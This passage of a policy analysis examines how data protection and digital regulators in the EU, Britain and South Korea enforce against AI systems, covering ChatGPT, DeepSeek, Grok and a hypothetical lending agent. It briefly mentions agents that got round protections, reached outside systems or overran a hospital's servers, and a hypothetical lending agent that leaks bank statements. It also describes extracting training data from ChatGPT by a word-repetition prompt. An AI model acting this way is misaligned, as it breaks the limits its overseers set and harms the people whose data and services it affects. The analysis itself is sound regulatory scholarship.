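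It is often hard to identify the controller when an agent acts. A travel company might rent an agent from a developer and tell it to book a customer's hotel. If the agent searches the customer's emails for her passport number without being told to, neither company chose that use of her data. Until the code settles such cases, each company has a reason to say the other is responsible.

### Opinion 28/2024 and the question of what a model contains

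European data protection authorities have argued about whether a trained model holds personal data. Hamburg's authority said in 2024 that a language model doesn't store any, because it contains only numerical relationships between fragments of words. On that view, data protection law covers the collection of training data and conversations with chatbots, but not the model itself. If models do store personal data, anyone who downloads an open-weight model may be holding information about thousands of people.

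Ireland's authority asked the EDPB whether AI models trained on personal data count as anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the EDPB (2024) concluded that they do not always. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in its training set, or obtain such data through ordinary questions. National authorities judge this case by case and must consider every method that someone is reasonably likely to use. The test is demanding for large models, since they can reveal training data. In 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to output real people's contact details from its training data by telling it to repeat a single word forever.

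The opinion also covers unlawfully trained models. For example, a French company might train a model on patients' posts copied from a private medical forum. If the company runs its own chatbot on the model, the data protection authority has to judge whether the original breach makes the chatbot unlawful too. If a hospital rents the model, the hospital should have made an appropriate check on how the company trained it. If the company has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, although the authority can still punish the original breach.

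An authority may order the company to delete the unlawful data and, in serious cases, the whole model. The opinion therefore gives developers a strong reason to use lawful training data, but no clear standard for proving anonymity. In 2026 the EDPB consulted on general guidance, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*.

### Data protection authorities under the AI Act

The GDPR and the AI Act often apply to the same system. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, describes the AI Act as product safety regulation and the GDPR as a law that directly protects fundamental rights. For a CV-screening tool, the AI Act governs whether the tool is fit to be sold, and the GDPR governs whether a particular employer may use a particular applicant's data in this way, so meeting the requirements of one law does not guarantee meeting those of the other.

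Article 74(8) of the AI Act covers high-risk systems for policing, border control, justice and elections, including face recognition for those purposes. Each country must make its data protection authority the market surveillance authority (the product supervisor) for these systems, or choose another body that is just as independent. This is fairly clearly because the police and border guards work for the government, and an agency that takes orders from a minister would be badly placed to take away their software. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, is the market surveillance authority for AI that those institutions use.

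Article 77 of the EU AI Act gives fundamental rights bodies the right to see companies' documents. If the documents don't show whether a system has broken the law, they can ask the market surveillance authority to arrange a technical test. An equality body with no power to fine may be unable to do anything more after that. A data protection authority can then use its own powers under the GDPR, which allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

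The two laws can also conflict. To find out whether a hiring tool disadvantages disabled applicants, its developer needs to know which applicants are disabled, but the GDPR restricts that kind of data. The proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI included a new article on using sensitive data to detect bias. In a joint opinion, the EDPB and EDPS supported the proposal's general aim but warned that some of its simplifications could weaken the protection of fundamental rights, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB, EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*.

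Companies have waited some time for official advice on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. Croatia's data protection authority, AZOP, confirms in *DMA and GDPR* that the EDPB is writing joint guidelines with the AI Office. In June 2026, the IAPP's *A view from Brussels* said that the IAPP expected a draft soon and possibly a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines are to cover transparency and risk assessment, among other subjects. A city council that assesses a hiring tool's effect on fundamental rights under the AI Act may also have to assess its effect on privacy under the GDPR. The AI Act lets the council build on the privacy assessment, but guidance on how much of that assessment it can reuse would help.

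### Italy's case against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked the chatbot in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after explaining its use of data more clearly, giving people a way to object to their data being used for training, and starting to ask users their age.

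The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ended its investigation of OpenAI with a decision adopted in November 2024 and announced on 20 December. It fined the company €15 million for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and for failing to inform people properly, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). OpenAI also had to pay for a public awareness campaign.

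A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that the judgment depended almost entirely on the procedural question of whether Italy was entitled to decide the case. OpenAI had no base in the EU when the Garante stopped ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. By the time of the fine, OpenAI had a base in Ireland, which put the Irish authority in charge of its cross-border cases.

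The court did not find that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT lawfully. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* treats the result as proof of a structural weakness. That seems right, even if OpenAI had ordinary business reasons for choosing Dublin. A company under investigation can move the case to another authority by opening an office, and the new authority then has to catch up on years of work.

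Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record in its subtitle as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". That is slightly too harsh, since Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, also fined the developer of the companion chatbot Replika €5 million in 2025. But the Garante's emergency order achieved more for ChatGPT's users than its fine on OpenAI did. The GDPR still allows such orders in urgent cases, for up to three months, even when another country's authority is in charge.

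### South Korea's measures against DeepSeek

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission persuaded the Chinese company DeepSeek to suspend downloads of its chatbot app without ordering it to. The commission began asking questions in January 2025, soon after the app launched in South Korea, and found that the app had sent user information to ByteDance, which owns TikTok. It judged that a proper fix would take considerable time and recommended a temporary suspension. DeepSeek agreed, and Korean app stores stopped offering the app at 6 p.m. on 15 February, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*.

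People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open, as Information Security Buzz reported. The measure therefore protected potential new users more than existing ones.

In April the regulator recommended that DeepSeek find a legal basis for sending data abroad and delete the user prompts it had already transferred. It also found that the app lacked safeguards for children under 14, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reports that DeepSeek then added age checks. Downloads resumed about two months after they stopped. By then DeepSeek had disclosed that it sent data to three companies in China and one in the United States, and had let users keep their data out of training. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes these changes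 as partial acceptance of the recommendations.

The same regulator, South Korea's PIPC, was much tougher in January 2025 with the payment company Kakao Pay, which had sent 40 million users' data to Alipay without their consent. Alipay had used the data to build a model that scored customers. The regulator imposed fines of 8.3 billion won (about $5.6 million) and ordered the model destroyed, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*.

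### Are privacy authorities good enforcers for AI?

Data protection authorities are arguably the most experienced AI enforcers outside China so far. They have restricted two of the world's best-known chatbots and ordered a company to destroy a model. The European AI Office has not yet issued an order. Data protection authorities also have years of experience dealing with companies that respond slowly to questions or move their headquarters.

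Data protection law can apply to some safety incidents that newer AI laws don't cover. For example, California's SB 53 might not require a report about an agent that overran a hospital's servers without hurting anyone. In Britain or the EU, the hospital would normally have to report it to the data protection authority within 72 hours, because losing access to patients' records is a data breach if it puts patients at risk. Britain's regulator has already questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about agents that got round protections or reached outside systems. It also questioned AISI, which tests companies' agents, about the institute's own agents. Richard Nevinson, the regulator's director of technology regulation, told companies that "the fact AI agents act with autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance," Stan reports.

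But experience in stopping a service doesn't necessarily prepare an authority to make a model safe. ChatGPT returned to Italy with better notices and an age question, and DeepSeek returned to Korean app stores with a new privacy policy. Those were sensible remedies for the problems the authorities had found, but they would not have stopped a chatbot from helping people write ransomware. Staff who are good at judging a legal basis for scraping may not know how to test for that.

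Privacy law can make safety work harder. To catch someone planning an attack over several weeks, a developer has to keep records of conversations, but data protection law pushes it to keep as little as possible for as short a time as possible. The conflict is manageable because preventing crime can justify keeping records, though the developer has to make that case and set limits. An authority that considered only privacy might make those limits too strict.

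The Korean deletion order shows that a remedy under data protection law can be out of proportion to the danger a model poses. A regulator could make a company delete a harmless appointment-booking model because it was built on stolen patient records, but the same regulator would have no grounds to act against a company that trained a model to design nerve agents using only chemical data, because that data isn't personal.

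## How regulators divide and share cases

A data protection authority that finds a danger its own law doesn't cover has to find another body that can deal with it, and the law has to let the authority share what it knows. Britain's main arrangement for this is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which Ofcom, the CMA and the data protection regulator launched in July 2020. The FCA was an observer at first and became the fourth full member in April 2021.

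The DRCF calls itself a "non-statutory forum". Parliament did not create it and gives it no budget, so its four members pay for its small central team. They choose its projects in a yearly plan, which for 2025–26 covers AI agents, cybersecurity and smart data (schemes that let customers move their data between companies), according to MLex's *UK digital regulators to focus on agentic AI, smart data, cybersecurity* (2025). In July 2026 the members published lessons from using generative AI in their own offices, according to SCL's *DRCF shares insights about innovating with generative AI* (2026).

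The plan the DRCF (2026) published in April adds research into consumers' attitudes to AI risks, a review of the regulatory measures for managing those risks, and a Research Lab through which the members coordinate their studies. The review could be the most useful of these. If it compares the four regulators' powers, it should show where none of them can act, as in the warfarin case.

The forum has also advised companies directly. Its AI and Digital Hub, a pilot that the government funded with about £2 million, ran for a year from April 2024. A company with a new product that fell under at least two of the forum's regulators could ask a question and get a free joint answer. A start-up therefore didn't have to ask Ofcom and the ICO separately and risk getting incompatible replies. The forum published anonymised answers for other companies to use. But the advice was informal and didn't bind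 the regulators, and the hub advised only companies that approached it.

The DRCF can't demand a document, fine anyone or decide which member takes a case. Several bodies whose work involves AI, including the medicines regulator, the PRA, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and AISI, are not members.

### What British regulators may tell each other

UK regulators can force companies to hand over confidential information, so Parliament restricts what regulators may do with it. Separate Acts cover the FCA, the CMA and Ofcom. Under each, an official who unlawfully discloses a business's confidential information can go to prison for up to two years.

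The Acts have exceptions, which lawyers call gateways. A regulator may usually disclose information to do its own job, and may pass it to certain other bodies for certain purposes. Suppose the FCA gets a bank's test results and notices that the same software may be misleading shoppers elsewhere. Before it sends the results to the CMA, its lawyers have to find a gateway that applies and remove anything the CMA doesn't need.

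Section 131 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it easier to send information to the data protection regulator by lifting nearly all other legal restrictions on giving it what it needs for its work. However, the regulator's own staff commit an offence if they disclose, without lawful authority, what they have learned about a business. Membership of the DRCF does not change these rules. Its four members can freely discuss a type of risk, but they have to be careful about sharing the file on a particular company.

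No statute links AISI to any regulator, though the Bank of England works with it by agreement. A regulator could show AISI a confidential document if the regulator needed help to do its own job, for example to find out why a model keeps failing. Information that AISI gets from developers is harder to pass on, because AISI holds it under voluntary agreements and depends on companies' trust.

### Duties to cooperate in the EU

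EU law makes much of this cooperation compulsory. Under the AI Act, a market surveillance authority that finds a risk to fundamental rights must inform the bodies that protect those rights and cooperate with them. An authority investigating a high-risk system that can't get information about the underlying model can send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. A German or Estonian official can therefore get information about a Californian developer's model through the Office.

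The Act also lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, if they have a confidentiality arrangement. AISI may not qualify, since the British government insists that it isn't a regulator.

Financial supervisors must pass relevant AI Act findings to the European Central Bank. Under DORA, they must also forward reports of major technology incidents to the EU's financial authorities, which consider whether other countries need to be informed.

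The most detailed rules apply to data protection authorities. They must answer one another's requests for help within a month. In a cross-border case, the lead authority must show its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they still disagree, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute with a binding decision, whereas the AI Board can only advise.

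Authorities in different fields must cooperate too. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Germany's competition authority could consider whether Meta had broken the GDPR, but had to consult the data protection authorities and couldn't contradict their decisions. The same reasoning probably applies to a banking supervisor that finds a data protection problem. None of these duties requires an authority to open a case.

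### The Grok investigations

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X found that they could get Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress real people, including children, in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports that users generated and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse on X.

Four authorities opened formal investigations within five weeks:

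| Opened in 2026 | Authority | Law | Company | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Ofcom | Online Safety Act | X | Open, with a narrower scope |
| 26 January | European Commission | Digital Services Act (DSA) | X | Undecided |
| 3 February | ICO | UK data protection law | X and xAI | No decision announced |
| 16 February | Ireland's Data Protection Commission | GDPR | X | No decision announced |

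Ofcom contacted X on 5 January. Ten days later, according to Ofcom (2026), X told the regulator that the Grok account could no longer make intimate images of people. No authority had made a finding by then, so publicity and the prospect of an investigation probably had more effect than any order.

Ofcom could investigate X because users shared the images there. It decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Online Safety Act mostly excludes chatbots that only talk privately to one user. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), could investigate both companies. It is asking whether they used people's data lawfully and built adequate safeguards into Grok (ICO, 2026). Turning a photograph of a real woman into a fake nude uses her personal data even if nobody shares the result, so data protection law covers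 the making of the image, which the Online Safety Act did not cover here.

The British regulators Ofcom and the ICO both issued updates on 3 February, and the ICO said it was in close contact with Ofcom, including through the DRCF. They did not announce a joint investigation, so X presumably has to respond to each separately.

X's European company is in Dublin, so Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, would normally help to enforce the DSA against it. Once the European Commission opened proceedings, the Irish regulator lost its DSA powers over the same suspected breaches and had to assist the Commission instead. It could still have used Ireland's Online Safety Code, which its chairman acknowledged gave it better powers to demand information. Irish Examiner's *Media watchdog asked to explain 'unacceptable' decision not to investigate X* reports that the regulator chose not to use the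 code because it thought the DSA's rules on systemic risk fitted the problem better.

Lynn Ruane, an independent senator, objected that an Irish investigation would not have interfered with the EU's. She had a good point, because a national regulator could have quickly checked X's written assurance to Irish officials that it had switched the function off worldwide on 20 January. Paul Murphy, a member of the Irish parliament, then reported that people in Ireland could still use the function by routing their connection through another EU country. Irish police were already looking into 200 reports of possible child abuse material on X.

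In September, Coimisiún na Meán opened an investigation into X's age checks and parental controls, according to *Irish regulator probes X over age checks* (Dina, 2026).

The Data Protection Commission (2026), which leads for the whole EU on X's use of personal data, kept its powers when the European Commission intervened because it enforces a different law. Both regulators and Ofcom are asking much the same question about how X assessed risk. The Data Protection Commission is asking, among other things, whether X assessed the risks to people's data beforehand, as the GDPR requires for risky uses. The European Commission is asking whether X sent it a risk assessment before adding Grok's functions, and Ofcom is asking whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the DSA mentioned Grok.

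After nine months, Ofcom dropped the child-safety part of its case against X for the time being. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that Ofcom had found that some unverified accounts could still open pornography behind X's age checks. X fixed the fault at once. It was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and Ofcom made no finding on it. Ofcom's investigation into illegal content continues.

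X's early changes may also have prevented Ofcom from using its strongest sanction, a court order to disrupt the service. Griffiths (2026) explains in *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, that Ofcom can seek such an order only while a service is still breaking the rules. He suggests letting Ofcom seek orders against services that have stopped breaking the rules but could easily start again, and giving it the power to require urgent interim action without waiting for a court.

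Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed its new ban on nudification tools as much as it needed to enforce the DSA. Slow enforcement supports her view, since no authority had announced a fine over Grok eleven months after its images spread. But the ban adds to the DSA by covering companies that supply such tools, even if no large platform is involved.

### An unfair lending agent in London and Frankfurt

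Suppose a bank makes personal loans in London and, through a German subsidiary, in Frankfurt. In January 2027 it is using an agent that it built on an American frontier model to decide on loan applications and write to applicants. The agent refuses people born abroad more often than others with the same income and payment history, and it has emailed some applicants' bank statements to strangers.

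In both London and Frankfurt, the bank has 72 hours to report the leak to the data protection authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In London, it must also promptly notify the FCA and PRA. In Frankfurt, if the leak counts as a major incident under DORA, the bank must report it within four hours of classifying it as major and within 24 hours of noticing it. The unfair refusals have no such deadline and could continue until an applicant complains or someone compares the results.

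In London, these bodies may act:

| Body | Legal basis | What it can demand from the bank | Can it reach the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA | Consumer Duty and lending rules | Records, an outside review, changes and compensation | Mainly through the bank's contract |
| PRA | Rules on model risk and outsourcing | Model records and stronger checks | Only for information bearing on financial stability |
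| Information Commission | UK GDPR and Data Protection Act | Records, better security, or an end to the processing | Yes, over its own handling of personal data |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission | Equality Acts 2006 and 2010 | Evidence and a plan to stop discriminating | Only if it suspects the developer of breaking equality law |
| AISI | None | Nothing | Only with the developer's consent |

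The Information Commission has the strongest legal basis for acting against the developer. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) says that organisations developing AI agents and those deploying them are both responsible for complying with data protection law. But if the bank caused the leak by giving the agent access to the wrong folders, the developer may have done nothing wrong.

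The position in Frankfurt depends on the date:

| Body | Legal basis | What it can demand | In force? | Can it reach the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaFin, the German financial supervisor | Banking law and DORA | Records, incident reports and changes at the bank | Now | Mainly through the bank's contract |
| BaFin | AI Act rules on credit scoring | Technical documents, training data, correction or withdrawal | From 2 December 2027 | Through a request to the AI Office |
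| Data protection commissioner of Hesse | GDPR | Records, better security, or an end to the processing | Now | Yes, perhaps through another EU authority |
| European AI Office | AI Act rules on general-purpose models | Documents, model access and changes to the model | Now | Yes, directly |
| Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency | Equal treatment law | A statement from the bank, but no changes | Now | No |

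If the bank is among the euro area's largest, the European Central Bank supervises its soundness together with BaFin.

Until December 2027, BaFin can't use the AI Act to make the bank test the agent for bias, keep the required technical records or assess its effect on borrowers' rights. Even after that, the bank may escape these duties if it never substantially modifies the agent. But the bank will probably have to replace the underlying model within a few years as the developer retires old versions, and that would arguably count as a substantial modification.

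German applicants still have some protection. The GDPR restricts fully automated refusals. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, bans discrimination in most personal lending up to €100,000. It also lets applicants ask for a person to explain and review an automated credit assessment. The AI Act already requires the bank to make clear to applicants that they are dealing with AI.

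The AI Office can order changes to the model itself, but it would need suitable grounds, and bias at one bank is unlikely to be a systemic risk. The bank could complain that the developer had failed to disclose a known limitation, which would give the Office a better reason to ask questions. The argument for systemic risk would be much stronger if twenty lenders using the same model all refused immigrants.

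The British and German data protection authorities would run separate cases, because no lead authority covers both cities now that Britain has left the EU. They could share some evidence by agreement. If the developer's European base is in Dublin, the Irish authority would probably lead on the developer's own breaches of the GDPR, and Hesse's commissioner would need the Irish authority's help.

### When several authorities act, and when none does

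Overlapping remits can let one authority act where another can't, as happened with xAI. In the lending case, the FCA could get customers compensated while the Information Commission found out why the agent had access to the bank statements, with each regulator better suited to its own task.

The drawback is that the bank would report one leak to five authorities, with different forms and deadlines, while its engineers were still trying to stop it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single portal for incident reports under several laws, including the GDPR and DORA. British regulators could start by agreeing on a common form, which wouldn't need new legislation because confidentiality law doesn't stop a company from sending the same report to several regulators.

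Authorities also have a legal reason to coordinate their fines. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that two authorities can punish a company for the same conduct under different laws, but only if the company could foresee this, the authorities coordinate closely and the total is proportionate. A court could overturn a fine if the authority that imposed it ignored the other's case.

The DSA avoids much of the duplication by letting the Commission take over a case. But if the Commission is slow, national authorities can't use the DSA to act on the same suspected breaches. A better arrangement for most AI cases would be a lead authority that collects the evidence once and shares it with the others, which would keep their powers. In Britain, the DRCF's members could agree on a lead themselves, though Parliament might first have to widen the legal gateways for sharing information.

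Gaps between regulators' remits get less attention than overlaps. A bank that has to answer the same question five times will complain to ministers, but people whose cases no regulator takes may not know of one another.

Suppose the agent also handles loans to small companies, and wrongly refuses those that have recently changed their name. Lending to a limited company is mostly outside the FCA's consumer credit rules. Data protection law doesn't protect companies, and discrimination law doesn't help because changing a name has nothing to do with race or sex. The PRA would be interested if the agent made bad loans, but turning away good customers is unlikely to endanger the bank. A small company could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which would look at that refusal and not the model. In Frankfurt, the AI Act's rules on credit scoring won't help these companies even after December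 2027, because they cover only the creditworthiness of people.
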